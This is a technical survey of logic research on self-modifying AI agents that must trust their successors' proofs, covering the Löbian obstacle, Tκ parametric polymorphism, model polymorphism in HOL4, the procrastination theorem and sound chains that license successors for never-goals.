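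However, the agents' strength does fall when they face a danger on a fixed date. As the date gets closer, they have fewer levels to draw on, and on the day itself they have only PA. Strength also falls if a designer tries to help by adding the axiom κ > 5 to the first agent's theory. Because the trust axiom replaces κ with κ–1, that agent can vouch only for a successor whose theory assumes κ > 4, so the line of successors is finite again. Fallenstein wrote a separate note on decreasing mathematical strength in one formalisation of the scheme, which MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) lists among the results of that December's workshop.

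### Pressing a button within κ steps

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe a failure in which each agent leaves a button for the next agent to press, so it is never pressed. They attribute this failure to too much trust. An agent that uses plain set theory cannot trust its later self, so it cannot justify waiting and presses the button. They conclude that a good solution to the Löbian obstacle must not reintroduce this endless delay.

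Tκ passes this test. Suppose A's goal at step t is that somebody presses the button at some step from t to t+κ, and each agent presses the button unless it proves that some other act serves its goal. A considers leaving the button to B.

If κ is above 0, A can wait. Either B presses at step t+1, or B proves that its own choice leads to a press between steps t+1 and t+1+κ. In the second case, the trust axiom implies a press between steps t+1 and t+κ, in time for A's goal.

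If κ is 0, the press has to come at step t, and the goal fails because A has not pressed. The statement A needs in order to hand the task on is therefore false when κ is 0. Tκ proves only statements that are true for every value of κ, so it cannot prove this one, and A presses now.

The same case also rules out sensible acts whose results take time. Suppose the goal is for a letter to arrive within κ steps, and the post takes three steps. No act makes the letter arrive immediately, so Tκ never proves that any act leads to the goal when κ = 0. An agent that acts only on such proofs would never justify posting the letter.

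A designer can get round this by rewriting the goal as a check on each step. For the button, the check might be "if this is step 1000 or later, somebody has pressed the button", where a press at the step itself counts. The agent must then prove that every step from t to t+κ passes. Before step 1000, the case κ = 0 requires nothing, and the agent may wait because it can show that its successor will either press or find a proof that covers the later steps. At step 1000, the case κ = 0 requires the agent to press if nobody has yet done so. For a letter that takes three days, the check must test whether the letter is in the post by step 997.

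Tκ cannot cover a goal that must be achieved eventually but has no deadline. The designer has to choose a deadline, and a late one lets the agents put off the work until then.

### What the agents believe about themselves

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff have doubts about the scheme, although it proves nothing false. They find the agent's state of belief odd. Whether the agent trusts its successor depends on whether κ is above 0, but no observation could tell it this, and κ does not stand for anything in its world, such as the date of a flood or the life of a machine.

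In a discussion under the forum post *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, Nate Soares describes an agent using parametric polymorphism that accepts that its successor's theory may be inconsistent if κ is 0. It builds the successor anyway, because its goal covers only the steps up to κ and is unaffected if the theory goes wrong after that. Accepting a possible disaster just after step κ does no harm in practice, alarming as it sounds, because the proof has to hold for every κ and therefore covers every later step.

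Their second doubt concerns theorems that other systems prove. Suppose another machine, also using Tκ, has proved that closing a valve at step t keeps every step from t to t+κ safe, and A knows that this proof exists but hasn't seen it. If κ is above 0, A can conclude that every step from t to t+κ–1 is safe, one step short of what its rule requires. If κ is 0, A can conclude nothing. So A may fail to close the valve, although the other machine reasons exactly as A does. The missing step doesn't matter with a successor, because a successor's proofs start one step later, but a contemporary's proofs start at the same time as A's and so leave A one step short.

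If the machine printed the proof, A could check it, but that would defeat the purpose when the proof is too long to check. The defect matters most for an agent that works alongside others of its own kind, because Tκ lets an agent trust its child but not an identical copy of itself.

### An oracle that always answers yes

The same forum post describes an attempt to remove κ from the goal. In this variant the agent consults an oracle, a black box that answers questions of the form "is κ greater than n?". The agent may take an act b if the oracle has answered yes for some n and Tκ proves "if κ > n, then b leads to the goal". The oracle answers yes to every question, but the agent does not know this. It takes κ to be a definite finite number, so it expects the answers to change to no eventually.

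The variant recovers strength because, once the oracle has confirmed κ > n, the agent can use all of PA+(n+1). But the agent's proofs about its successors now concern worlds in which the oracle answers no at some point. In such a world, a line of agents that keep putting off a button press ends when one of them gets the answer no, finds no act it may take, and falls back on pressing the button. In the real world the oracle never answers no, so nobody presses the button. The author concedes this weakness and compares the variant to the guarded chain, which also keeps its strength. To fix the problem, the author proposes allowing only goals whose failure would show after finitely many steps, which brings the scheme back to never-goals.

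The post's title refers to a further idea that did not work, which was to let κ range over ordinals so that the agents could prove that their line is infinite. The trust axiom needs κ–1, but some ordinals have no immediate predecessor. One is ω, the first infinite ordinal, because there is no largest finite number. The author later marked the construction as erroneous for this reason.

Soares reports that Fallenstein had a version with ordinals that does work and can express some goals that plain Tκ cannot. One example is a task that the agents must do eventually, but for which they can wait a while before choosing a deadline. A counter that must drop at each step can stand at ω, and its first drop takes it to some finite number, which sets the deadline. Every such line of agents is still finite within the theory, because ordinals cannot descend forever. Soares adds that some goals remain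 difficult to express, for reasons closely related to the problem of the button.

### Model polymorphism in HOL

In 2015 Fallenstein and the computer scientist Ramana Kumar put a relative of Tκ into working software. HOL4 is a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a formal proof. Its logic, HOL, is a higher-order logic, which can quantify over sets and functions as well as numbers. Kumar and collaborators had already defined inside HOL4 what it means for HOL to prove something and what counts as a model of HOL, according to MIRI's *New paper* (2015). In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) used these definitions to obtain trust, meaning that if HOL proves a statement, then the statement is true.

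By Gödel's theorem, HOL cannot supply such a principle for itself, so they add an assumption from set theory, that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. This is an uncountable size that cannot be reached by collecting all the subsets of a smaller set or by uniting fewer than that many smaller sets. A set of this size is large enough to hold a model of all of HOL. To derive trust, they first use a soundness theorem from the earlier work, which shows that whatever HOL proves is true in every model. They then use about 1,800 lines of code, with 1,000 lines of supporting proof, to show for each given statement that being true in this model is equivalent to being true.

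One such cardinal gives trust only once, because the proofs that the principle covers may use the ordinary axioms of HOL but may not assume the cardinal. With n+1 nested cardinals, they may assume n. This repeats the finite sequence PA, PA+1, PA+2 in a different logic.

Fallenstein and Kumar's example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file and that can replace itself with an updated version. If every update has to keep the old proof checker, a single use of trust is enough. If an update may change the checker too, trust has to work again for each later version. For this they adapt model polymorphism, an idea from Fallenstein and Soares, in *Vingean Reflection*. Write LCA(t) for the assumption that there are t strongly inaccessible cardinals, one inside another. The system installs a new version v only if it comes with a proof in HOL of this statement:

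> For every number t, if LCA(t), then v is safe for t updates.

Here t does the work of κ. HOL4 proves that if such a proof exists, then for every t, if LCA(t+1), v is safe for t updates. The guarantee now costs one more cardinal than before. To verify the initial system, the designer again treats zero separately:

1. For t = 0, the designer checks the system's own behaviour and leaves the replacement mechanism aside.
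2. For t+1 updates, the designer may assume LCA(t+1). The system is safe for t+1 updates if every version it could install is safe for t updates, and the principle gives exactly that.

The extra cardinal cancels out the update the system has just used. The statement the designer proves about the initial system has the same form as the one the system requires of its replacements, so each version can license the next by the same argument indefinitely. The name comes from the proof, which constructs a slightly different model of HOL for each t.

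To drop the condition and conclude that the system is safe for any number of updates, the designer has to accept LCA(t) for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar note that this follows from a much stronger assumption, the existence of a Mahlo cardinal. Set theorists regularly use such assumptions, but the usual axioms, if consistent, cannot prove them. Tκ needs a weaker assumption, since its soundness rests on PA alone. With the stronger assumption, the designer can state unconditionally that the system stays safe for ever, which no agent on Tκ can do. The versions themselves still prove only the conditional statement, so the designer works in a stronger theory than any of them.

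Fallenstein and Kumar left applying this method to a running self-modifying system for later work. They compared their method with Milawa, a theorem prover that can replace its entire proof checker. Milawa accepts a new checker only with a proof that the old one could already prove everything the new one proves. Their method would instead require a proof that whatever the new checker accepts is true, so a new version could prove things that the old one could not.

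## The procrastination theorem and the origin of the general claim (December 2013)

The guarded chain has full trust at every link but is unsound, while Fallenstein's Tκ is sound but lacks full trust. Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong proved that if every theory in an endless chain fully trusts the next, every theory in the chain is unsound, so no guard could have preserved both properties.

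Yudkowsky (2013) wrote up the result in *The Procrastination Paradox*, a short technical note that MIRI released with six others from its December 2013 workshop. Most of the work came from earlier workshops. He called the result the Procrastination Theorem, after agents that keep putting off a job. The agents' reasoning has the same structure as the proof.

### Agents that leave a button to their successors

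For each n = 0, 1, 2, …, agent n acts at time step n and reasons in the theory T_n. All the agents share the goal that a certain button is pressed at some step. Each agent can either press the button or leave it alone and build the next agent. It must press the button unless its theory proves that a later agent will.

In a finite line this rule works. Take the line that starts from PA+3, with four agents:

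| Agent's theory | Does the theory prove that a later agent presses? | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| PA+3 | Yes, because it trusts PA+2 | Leaves the button |
| PA+2 | Yes, because it trusts PA+1 | Leaves the button |
| PA+1 | Yes, because it trusts PA | Leaves the button |
| PA | No, because there is no later agent | Presses |

PA proves that no agent comes after the last one. Since PA is consistent, it does not also prove that a later agent presses, so the last agent has to press. PA+1 proves that PA is consistent, so the agent that uses it can conclude that the last agent will press. The two agents before it reach the same conclusion by trusting the next agent's theory. The first three agents put off pressing, the fourth presses, and everything they have proved is true.

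Now suppose that the line has no end and that every T_n fully trusts T_{n+1}. If agent 0 leaves the button, agent 1 will either press it or leave it too. If agent 1 presses it, the goal is achieved. If agent 1 leaves it, T_1 must prove that a later agent presses, and because T_0 trusts T_1, agent 0 can conclude that a later agent does press. Somebody presses in either case, so agent 0 may leave the button.

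Agent 1 can argue the same way about agent 2, and agent 2 about agent 3, so no agent ever presses the button.

None of these agents makes a reasoning error. Each agent is right if the next one is, but none is right independently of the others. In the finite line, the agent using PA did not depend on the others to be right, because it pressed the button itself.

The rule is idealised because an agent can be sure it has to press only if it knows that no proof of a later press exists, and a search through infinitely many proofs never ends. This problem doesn't arise in the endless line, where every agent finds a short proof. Agents that search only up to some limit are a separate case, because the limit changes the logical form of "a later agent presses".

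### The proof

The proof removes the agents and keeps only the theories. For each number i, let φ(i) be this statement:

> Some later theory T_j, with j greater than i, does not prove φ(j).

The statement refers to itself, which the diagonal lemma allows. Agent j presses exactly when T_j does not prove that a later agent presses, so φ(i) means that some agent after agent i presses the button.

The first part of the proof shows that T_i proves φ(i). The reasoning takes place inside T_i.

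1. Suppose that φ(i) is false. Then every later theory T_j proves φ(j).
2. In particular, T_{i+1} proves φ(i+1).
3. T_i trusts T_{i+1}, so φ(i+1) is true. This means that some theory after T_{i+1} does not prove its own φ.
4. That theory also comes after T_i, so φ(i) is true, which contradicts the supposition.

The second part is an argument about the whole chain, made from outside it. The four lines work for every i, so every theory T_j proves φ(j). But φ(i) states that some later theory T_j does not prove φ(j). So φ(i) is false for every i, and every theory in the chain proves a false statement.

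Löb's theorem plays no part in this. The proof needs the diagonal lemma and, at each link, trust in the single statement φ(i+1).

T_0 cannot carry out the second part itself, unless it is inconsistent. It can prove that any particular agent leaves the button unpressed, because each agent's proof is a finite object that PA can check. If T_0 could also prove that *all* the agents leave the button unpressed, it would prove both φ(0) and its negation. The hydras and the guards followed the same pattern, in which a statement is provable for each number but not for all numbers at once.

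The theorem gives another proof that the naive chain is inconsistent. Because the chain's definition explicitly makes every T_n trust T_{n+1}, PA proves this for all n in a single statement. PA can then carry out the four lines of the proof for all i at once, which shows that every φ(i) is false. T_0 contains PA and also proves φ(0), so it is inconsistent. To stay consistent, a fully trusting chain needs something like Herreshoff's guard.

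A similar limit applies to much weaker trust, where each theory in a sequence proves only that the next is consistent. Łełyk and Walsh record a result by Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay that the theories cannot all be consistent if a program can list the sequence and PA proves that each theory in it proves the next one consistent.

The theorem also applies to any tail of a chain. If a designer gives up full trust at the first thousand links but has it at every later link, the theories from the thousandth onward form an endless chain with full trust, so all of them are unsound. A chain of sound theories must therefore lack full trust at infinitely many links, although it may have full trust along stretches of any finite length.

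### What the proof relies on

The chain has to be endless. In the chain that starts from PA+3, the proof fails at the last theory, because the proof's second line refers to the next theory and there is none.

Since φ(i) is a statement about all later theories, arithmetic must also contain a formula that expresses "T_j proves x" for any j and x. A program that lists the axioms of every theory in the chain provides such a formula. T_i must also prove that the theory the formula places next is the one T_i trusts, or the third line of the proof would not follow from the second. If a program can list the chain, T_i can prove this, because theories of this strength correctly identify any given member of such a sequence, as Łełyk and Walsh point out.

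Under full trust, a designer cannot escape by making the definition more complicated, provided that arithmetic can express the definition and that each theory proves there is a next theory under it and trusts whichever theory that is. φ(i) is then longer, but it is still a statement of arithmetic, and full trust covers all of those.

The case is different if trust covers only some kinds of statement. Łełyk and Walsh construct infinite sequences, which no program can list, where every theory is sound for Σ2 statements and proves that the next one is too. The definition of these sequences is so complex that φ(i) is no longer a Σ2 statement, so the trust doesn't cover it. These sequences are of little use for building agents, because if each agent computes its successor's axioms, a program that simulates the agents can list the chain.

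For a chain that a program can list, φ(i) is a Σ2 statement. It asserts that *there is* a later theory such that *every* proof in that theory ends in something other than φ(j). The claim that after some day nobody ever catches smallpox again has the same form. Trust in Σ2 statements is therefore enough for the theorem, so a designer who keeps that trust cannot avoid the theorem by giving up trust in more complex statements.

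Łełyk and Walsh start from a version of this that Walsh and Fedor Pakhomov had proved earlier. They call a theory 2-consistent if no true Π2 statement contradicts it, which is equivalent to soundness for Σ2 statements. Pakhomov and Walsh showed that no program can list an infinite sequence of 2-consistent theories in which each theory proves the next one 2-consistent. The theories only need to contain a fragment of arithmetic much weaker than PA, so a designer could not avoid the problem by starting from a theory weaker than PA.

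The theorem guarantees that each theory proves a false Σ2 statement. The theories in the guarded chain also prove a simpler false statement, the Σ1 statement that some guard fails.

The button helps to explain φ(i), but the proof doesn't depend on the agents' goal. T_i proves φ(i) whether the agents want a button pressed or a dam kept intact, so truth and full trust are incompatible in such a chain for any goal. The goal affects only how much harm the false theorem can do. Agents that only guard a dam lose nothing as long as the theories are consistent.

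The theorem does not rule out a design that limits trust to some kind of statement simpler than φ(i+1). The third line of the proof needs trust in φ(i+1), so under such a limit the line has no justification, and the theories might all be sound.

### A press that no clock reaches

In the endless line of agents, every agent's theory proves that a later agent will press the button, yet none ever does. The theories need not be inconsistent. Fallenstein describes the guarded chain's theories as consistent but unsound.

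As Yudkowsky states the theorem, all the theories in such a chain have only nonstandard models. This is the same as saying that they are unsound, because the ordinary numbers are a model of T_i exactly when everything T_i proves is true of them.

Since T_0 proves φ(0), every model of T_0 contains some element j for which "T_j does not prove φ(j)" holds, meaning that agent j presses the button. For every ordinary number j, however, T_j does prove φ(j), and PA proves this, so it holds in the model too. The j that presses must therefore be one of the model's extra elements.

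So inside the model, somebody presses the button at step j. A clock that starts at 0 and ticks once per step will reach every ordinary number but never j. The designer takes "at some time" to mean an ordinary step, but the axioms also allow a step like j.

A single step j is enough for all the agents. In a fully trusting chain each theory contains the next, so a model of T_0 is also a model of every later theory. Since j comes after every ordinary step, it comes after every agent's turn. All the agents' theorems about the button can therefore hold in one structure, which is why no contradiction arises.

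In the guarded chain, the first agent whose guard fails presses the button. Each model of T_0 has such an agent, at a nonstandard number k, and T_k then has the same theorems as PA. To prove that a later agent presses, T_k would have to prove that some later theory does not prove a certain statement. A theory that leaves anything unproved is consistent, and every theory in the chain contains PA, so T_k would also have to prove PA consistent. PA cannot do this, so neither can T_k, and agent k presses. Every earlier agent leaves the button unpressed because its guard holds and the usual argument applies.

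T_0 proves, for each ordinary natural number n, that agent n does not press the button. It also proves that some agent presses it. Logicians call such a theory ω-inconsistent. It can still be consistent in the usual sense, because deriving a contradiction from these theorems would take all of them, and a proof can use only finitely many.

Experience does not correct the mistake either. Agent 1,000,000 may have a complete record of a million steps in which no agent pressed the button, and its theory still proves that the button will be pressed.

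### From the theorem to a general lesson

Yudkowsky states the result for theories that extend PA and prove one another sound. Fallenstein and Soares extended it in 2014 by putting the button in a model where agents compare expected utilities. An act's expected utility is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

Their agent has two parts. One, which they call the suggester, proposes an act together with a proof that the act's expected utility is at least that of a default act. The other checks the proof. The agent takes the proposed act if the proof is valid and otherwise takes the default. The designer need not trust the suggester, however clever it is, because the agent never acts on a proposal without a valid proof.

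In the button case the default is to press, which has utility 1. An agent that waits will be in the same situation at the next step, with the same program, so Fallenstein and Soares define the utility of waiting as the utility of whatever the agent does next. The proof that waiting is acceptable has two cases. If the agent takes the default next time, it presses, and the utility is 1. Otherwise it will have found a proof that its next act has a utility of at least 1, and if it trusts its own later proofs, it can conclude now that the utility will be at least 1. Waiting is therefore worth at least as much as pressing, and the agent may wait at every step.

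The definition does not rule out the error. For an agent that always waits, it requires only that the utility of waiting equal the utility of waiting. Any value satisfies that, including 1, even though the button is never pressed and the designer would have assigned 0.

An agent that fully trusts its own theory in this way has an inconsistent theory, by Gödel's theorem, so it could justify any act. Fallenstein and Soares use the button to argue that the trouble goes beyond this inconsistency. The agent's informal reasoning doesn't involve proofs of contradictions, and they write that all it takes is "a sufficient amount of trust in the reasoning of the agent's successor".

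An agent that uses plain set theory, by contrast, presses the button because it cannot justify waiting, but for the same reason it cannot justify rewriting itself, even when the rewrite is obviously safe. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as the way set theory solves the procrastination paradox, and they warn that a solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

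They claim only that "naive approaches" lead to one problem or the other in one particular model based on formal logic. They concede that reasoning about the physical world purely by logic is unrealistic, but they give two reasons to study agents that do so. First, an AI system would probably use formal logic to get very high confidence in some property of a later version's code. Second, Paul Christiano and colleagues had proposed a system that uses probabilities instead of proofs as a way around the obstacle, and it turned out to permit almost the same endless delay. They therefore think problems of this type will probably matter in some form for future AI, and they conclude that finding a fully satisfying solution remains an open problem.

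The paradox needs infinitely many steps. A known deadline removes it, because the line of agents is then finite and the last one presses the button. A small preference for pressing earlier also removes it. If the value drops a little with each step, waiting is always worth less than pressing now, and no consistent theory that can prove this will also prove that waiting is at least as good. Both remedies change the goal, and a designer who accepts the new goal has no reason to worry about the paradox.

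A deadline does not help if the agents do not know about it. Suppose the machinery breaks down permanently after step 999 and none of the agents' theories includes this as an axiom. A thousand agents will each have had a valid proof that a later agent would press the button, yet it will remain unpressed. The failure therefore does not require endless time, only agents that reason as though there will always be a next one. People asked to get the button pressed would see that somebody has to press it, but a logic that permits every delay does not account for this.

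The general claim goes further than either work. The theorem shows that an endless chain whose theories can describe the chain cannot have both soundness and full trust. The claim adds that a designer who chooses soundness must also leave some goals uncompleted, which the theorem does not imply. Fallenstein's Tκ fits the claim, since it proves nothing false but cannot cover a goal that has no deadline. But one example does not show that every sound scheme with limited trust would fail in the same way.

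## A true chain for goals that say something never happens (December 2013)

The proof of the procrastination theorem needs every theory to trust the next about φ(i+1), which is a Σ2 statement, so a chain whose trust covers only simpler statements could still be both endless and true. Paul Christiano and Benja Fallenstein constructed such a chain at the same December 2013 workshop, and Fallenstein described it in one of the seven notes that MIRI announced on 31 December. Each theory in this chain proves only that the next one is consistent, whereas each theory in Herreshoff's chain proves that everything the next one proves is true.

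### Consistency in place of full trust

For every number n, T_n consists of the axioms of PA and one more:

> If ψ(n), then T_{n+1} is consistent.

The guard ψ(n) is the same as Herreshoff's, except that it concerns ZFC (ZF with the axiom of choice). PA can check ψ(n) for any particular n, so T_n proves outright that T_{n+1} is consistent.

Without the guard the chain would collapse like the naive one, because T_0 would again prove its own consistency. With the guard, PA does not prove that *every* T_n proves the next theory consistent, and Fallenstein notes that T_0 would be inconsistent if it did. (A theorem of Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay, which Łełyk and Walsh record, has the same content: a program can list an endless sequence of sound theories that each prove the next consistent.)

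The extra axiom, "T_{n+1} is consistent", is a simple never-statement meaning that no number encodes a proof of 0 = 1 in T_{n+1}. Herreshoff's T_n instead has infinitely many trust axioms, one for each formula, and each can be as complex as the formula it mentions.

### Why the theories are consistent and true

The consistency proof follows the one for Herreshoff's chain. If ZFC were inconsistent, some guard ψ(k) would be the first to fail. T_k would then have the same theorems as PA, T_{k–1} the same as PA plus "PA is consistent", and so on back to T_0. T_0 would therefore be equivalent to PA with k layers of consistency statements, instead of PA+k as in Herreshoff's proof. ZFC proves that this theory is consistent too. The rest of the argument, which uses Gödel's second theorem, stays the same, so T_0 is consistent if ZFC is.

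If T_{n+1} proved a contradiction, that proof could be checked in T_n, so T_n would prove T_{n+1} inconsistent. But T_n also proves T_{n+1} consistent, so T_n would itself be inconsistent. Since T_0 is consistent, every later theory is consistent by induction.

The soundness of T_n now follows in one step, because its only axiom beyond PA is that T_{n+1} is consistent, which is true. All the axioms of T_n are therefore true, and so is everything that follows from them. This argument does not work for Herreshoff's chain, because under his axioms whatever T_{n+1} proves is true, and the consistency of T_{n+1} does not guarantee that.

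The derivation of the false theorem F, "some guard fails", also breaks down here. Herreshoff's T_n can infer F from "T_{n+1} proves F" because it trusts T_{n+1}. Christiano and Fallenstein's T_n can use only the consistency of T_{n+1}, and a consistent theory can prove a false Σ1 statement such as F.

An agent using Herreshoff's T_0 can prove that its line of successors will end, but an agent using the new T_0 can't prove either that its line will end or that it won't. The new T_0 is sound, so it can't prove the false claim that some guard fails. It also can't prove that all the guards hold. If ZFC were inconsistent, the axioms of the new T_0 would be true and yet a guard would fail, so a proof that all the guards hold would let ZFC prove its own consistency.

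The proof above assumes that ZFC is consistent, but the theories would be true even if it were not. In that case, infinitely many numbers would encode contradictions, because adding idle lines to a proof gives another proof. Every T_n would then have a failing guard at n or later, so it would amount to PA with finitely many layers of true consistency statements. The line of agents would end at the first failing guard, because the agent there would have only PA and could not license a successor, but nothing the agents had proved up to then would be false.

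### A licence for "do not destroy the world"

Any never-statement proved by a consistent theory containing PA is true, but to license a successor, a builder has to *prove* this about the successor's theory. T_n can prove it with the following argument. If T_{n+1} proved "this never happens" and the thing did happen, T_{n+1} would also prove that it happened, and so would be inconsistent. Łełyk and Walsh note that a fragment of arithmetic much weaker than PA already proves that consistency and soundness for never-statements are equivalent.

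Fallenstein's example of a suitable goal is "do not destroy the world". It is a never-goal if, for each time t, a finite calculation can settle whether the world has been destroyed by t. Fallenstein says this holds if the world is computable and only a bounded amount of computation can happen in it before t. If a machine could complete infinitely many steps within an hour, checking that hour might never finish, and the goal could be more complex than Π1.

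The rule of action requires a proof that if an act happens, then either nothing of importance happens or the goal comes about. "Nothing of importance happens" can also be a never-statement, meaning that the world does not differ at any step from how it would have been without the agents. The whole condition then has finite counterexamples, each consisting of a step at which the act happens, a step at which the agents have changed something, and a step at which the world no longer stands.

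Suppose that agent A uses T_0 and considers building B, which uses T_1.

1. A checks that the number 0 does not encode a contradiction in ZFC. With the extra axiom, this proves that T_1 is consistent.
2. A reads B's design and proves that B takes an act c only if T_1 proves "if c happens, then nothing of importance happens or the world stands for ever".
3. If B finds no such proof, it does nothing, and nothing of importance happens.
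4. If B takes some act c, the statement in line 2 has a proof in T_1. Suppose that it is false. It then has a counterexample, and T_1 can check the three steps that make it up. T_1 would prove both the statement and its negation, contrary to line 1.
5. So in either case nothing of importance happens or the world stands for ever, and A may build B.

B can license a successor on T_2 in the same way, after checking the number 1.

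The argument also depends on how the act is described. A finite calculation can check "B presses this key at step 12" but not "B keeps the valve shut for ever", and the argument fails for the second kind of act. The statement "if the valve stays shut for ever, the dam never bursts" is false only if the valve does stay shut for ever, which no finite calculation can show. A consistent theory could prove this statement even when it is false, by first proving the false claim that the valve will open one day. A designer can avoid the problem by describing every act as a single event, such as switching on a machine that holds the valve shut, and counting the machine's later behaviour among the consequences.

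The chain also works for a goal that tolerates a small total risk. Suppose that chance in the world works like a series of coin tosses with known odds. For each time t, a finite calculation then gives the probability that the world has ended by t. The goal can be that this probability never reaches one in a million, which is still a goal that something never happens.

### How much mathematics the agents keep

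Every T_n proves everything that T_{n+1} proves. The one axiom that T_{n+1} adds to PA is a never-statement, and T_n trusts T_{n+1} about those, so T_n proves that axiom. It can then reproduce any proof in T_{n+1}, including proofs of statements that its trust does not cover.

As in Herreshoff's chain, each successor still has slightly fewer theorems than its parent. The missing theorems include statements that something never happens, the kind these agents act on. For example, a machine might search for a contradiction in T_1 and open a floodgate if it finds one. A can prove the machine harmless, but B, which reasons in T_1, cannot.

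This loss is limited, because every agent's theory, however late in the chain, contains PA with any finite number of layers of consistency statements. The step-by-step argument that showed Herreshoff's theories contain every PA+k also proves this.

Fallenstein's own argument about strength uses ordinals, which cannot keep falling forever along a chain. Pakhomov and Walsh (2018), in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, define a theory's proof-theoretic ordinal as the least upper bound of the lengths of the orderings that a simple program can compute and that the theory proves to contain no infinite descent. Fallenstein's argument does not show at which agent the ordinal stops falling, or how far it might fall before then. Fallenstein conjectured that it never falls and that every T_n has the same ordinal as PA, ε0, which is the limit of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on, but had not had time to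 check.

A result about true never-statements (Π1 sentences) supports the conjecture. In *IΣ1 + Con(IΣ1)*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, the logician Avigad (2013) explains that adding such a sentence to a theory does not change which programs the theory proves always to halt. He believes the observation is due to Georg Kreisel. Suppose that PA, with the help of a true never-statement, proves that some program always finds an answer. A modified program can search for an answer and for a counterexample to the never-statement at the same time, and PA alone proves that this program always halts. Because no counterexample exists, it always finds the same answer as the original.

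Each T_n is PA plus one true never-statement, so every theory in the chain proves the same functions computable as PA does. The ordinal stays at ε0 for a similar reason. The usual calculation of PA's ordinal translates its proofs into infinitely long ones, in which "this never happens" can be proved by checking every moment separately. A true never-statement has a very short proof of this kind, so adding it as an axiom does not raise the ordinal. By both measures, strength stays the same along the whole chain, rather than falling until some unknown agent.

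The strength of the theories in this chain also never exceeds PA's. In the hydra game, the number of cuts that a hydra can survive grows faster with its size than any function that PA proves computable. So no T_n proves that hydras of all heights die, whereas all of Herreshoff's theories do. If a plan's safety depends on that fact, an agent using Herreshoff's T_0 could approve the plan, but an agent using this chain might have to reject it.

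Replacing PA with a stronger true theory gives the designer more mathematics. The guard should then check for a contradiction in T_0 itself, as in a variant that Fallenstein describes. T_0 is consistent, because if it had a contradiction, it would amount to the stronger theory plus finitely many true consistency statements, and that theory is consistent.

Pakhomov and Walsh point out that endless descents of this kind occur only among artificial theories, and the theories mathematicians normally use seem to form an order without them. An agent doesn't need natural-looking axioms. But mathematicians have worked with PA for more than a century without finding a contradiction, and nobody has comparable experience with T_0, so confidence in T_0 has to come from the proof above.

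### Goals that somebody must complete

This is a true chain that licenses successors without end, so it meets two of the conditions in the general claim. It gives up full trust, since T_n trusts T_{n+1} only about statements that something never happens and whatever else it can prove without relying on trust.

T_n does not trust even PA about goals that something eventually happens. If it did, it would trust PA about Π2 statements, which include PA's theorems that hydras of each given height die. T_n could then conclude that hydras of all heights die, which it cannot in fact prove. Adding more true consistency statements would not help, because they are all statements that something never happens, and adding them does not change which programs T_n can prove halt.

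Suppose that A's goal is for a letter to arrive at some time, and that only a successor, B, can carry it. B will set out only if T_1 proves that its route leads to the letter's arrival. T_1 is sound, so if B sets out, the letter will arrive. But A can prove only that T_1 is consistent, and a consistent theory can prove that a letter will arrive even if it never does. A therefore cannot approve B, and the letter is never sent. This agent fails by refusing a plan that would work, whereas the agent with the leaking roof, on Herreshoff's T_0, failed by carrying out a plan that could not work.

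The chain avoids the endless delay of the procrastination paradox. Under the same rule as before, either agent 0 presses the button or T_0 proves that somebody will press it later. Everything T_0 proves is true, so the button gets pressed in both cases. Here an agent can press the button itself, so the goal does not depend on licensing a successor to do it.

The chain can also handle a goal with a deadline. A finite check can settle whether a letter arrives by Friday, so trust about statements that something never happens covers this goal too. A can therefore license B to carry the letter if the goal includes the date.

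### Whether a never-goal agent loses anything

An agent whose only goal is a never-goal uses trust only when it infers "this act is safe" from "my successor's theory proves that this act is safe". The chain provides exactly that trust, so full trust would add nothing for licensing.

An agent could make more use of other machines' mathematics if it could accept Π2 statements without seeing their proofs. Suppose a machine using T_1 has proved that a pump's control program always halts, and A needs this fact to prove a dam safe. "The program always halts" is a Π2 statement, so A cannot accept it without seeing the proof. But A can accept that the dam never bursts if the other machine proves that too. A therefore loses only convenience, as long as the machine that proves the useful fact can also prove the conclusion.

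Trust also runs in only one direction. A can accept never-statements from any machine that uses T_1 or a later theory, but not from one that uses T_0, even an exact copy of A. B cannot accept a result just because A proved it, and must reject even a printed proof if the proof uses the axiom that T_1 is consistent. Full trust would not remove this restriction, since Herreshoff's chain has the same one.

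A more serious limitation comes from the rule of action. Suppose the dam will burst unless somebody repairs it every year. The rule lets agents do nothing, so a line of agents can all follow it while the dam decays. A can prove that any action B takes will be safe, but not that B will find a proof in time and act on it. Even full trust would not let A prove this, because trust concerns only whether B's proofs are correct, not whether B finds them.

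A designer can deal with this by giving every agent a fallback, such as a machine that repairs the dam forever once switched on. PA must prove that switching it on is enough to keep the dam from ever bursting. Each agent switches on the machine unless it has proved that some other act keeps the dam from ever bursting. A can prove both cases safe, the fallback by its own reasoning and the other act by trusting T_1. The guarantee is now that the dam never bursts, and it no longer includes the alternative that nothing of importance happens.

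Most systems people want to build must do useful work as well as avoid disasters. The operating system that Fallenstein and Kumar describe must never overwrite a certain file, however often it replaces itself, but its owner presumably also wants it to run programs. The rule about the file is a never-goal, so trust about never-statements is enough for each version to pass it to the next. The versions can do the rest of their work by methods nobody has proved correct, as long as each act comes with a proof that it does not overwrite the file.

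## Logics in which a system can vouch for itself (2001–2024)

In a true chain, no theory has to vouch for itself, because each agent's theory differs from its parent's. Fallenstein's Tκ is a single theory, but its trust in itself depends on an unknown number. Three other proposals change the logic, or the arithmetic beneath it, so that a system can vouch for itself more directly. The proof of Löb's theorem relies on the three provability conditions. Dan Willard's theories are too weak to prove all three. Nik Weaver keeps all three but changes what an agent must prove before it acts. Seth Ahrenbach, who works with logics of knowledge and belief, drops one of the conditions.

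### Arithmetic without unlimited growth

Longer proofs have larger code numbers. PA can join any two proofs because it proves that any two numbers have a sum and a product, so some number is always large enough to code the result. An operation is total in a theory if the theory proves that the operation always has a result. Willard (2001), in *Self-Verifying Axiom Systems, the Incompleteness Theorem and Related Reflection Principles*, studied theories in which multiplication is not total. In some of them, neither addition nor even the step from a number to the next one is total, so these theories leave open whether there is a largest number.

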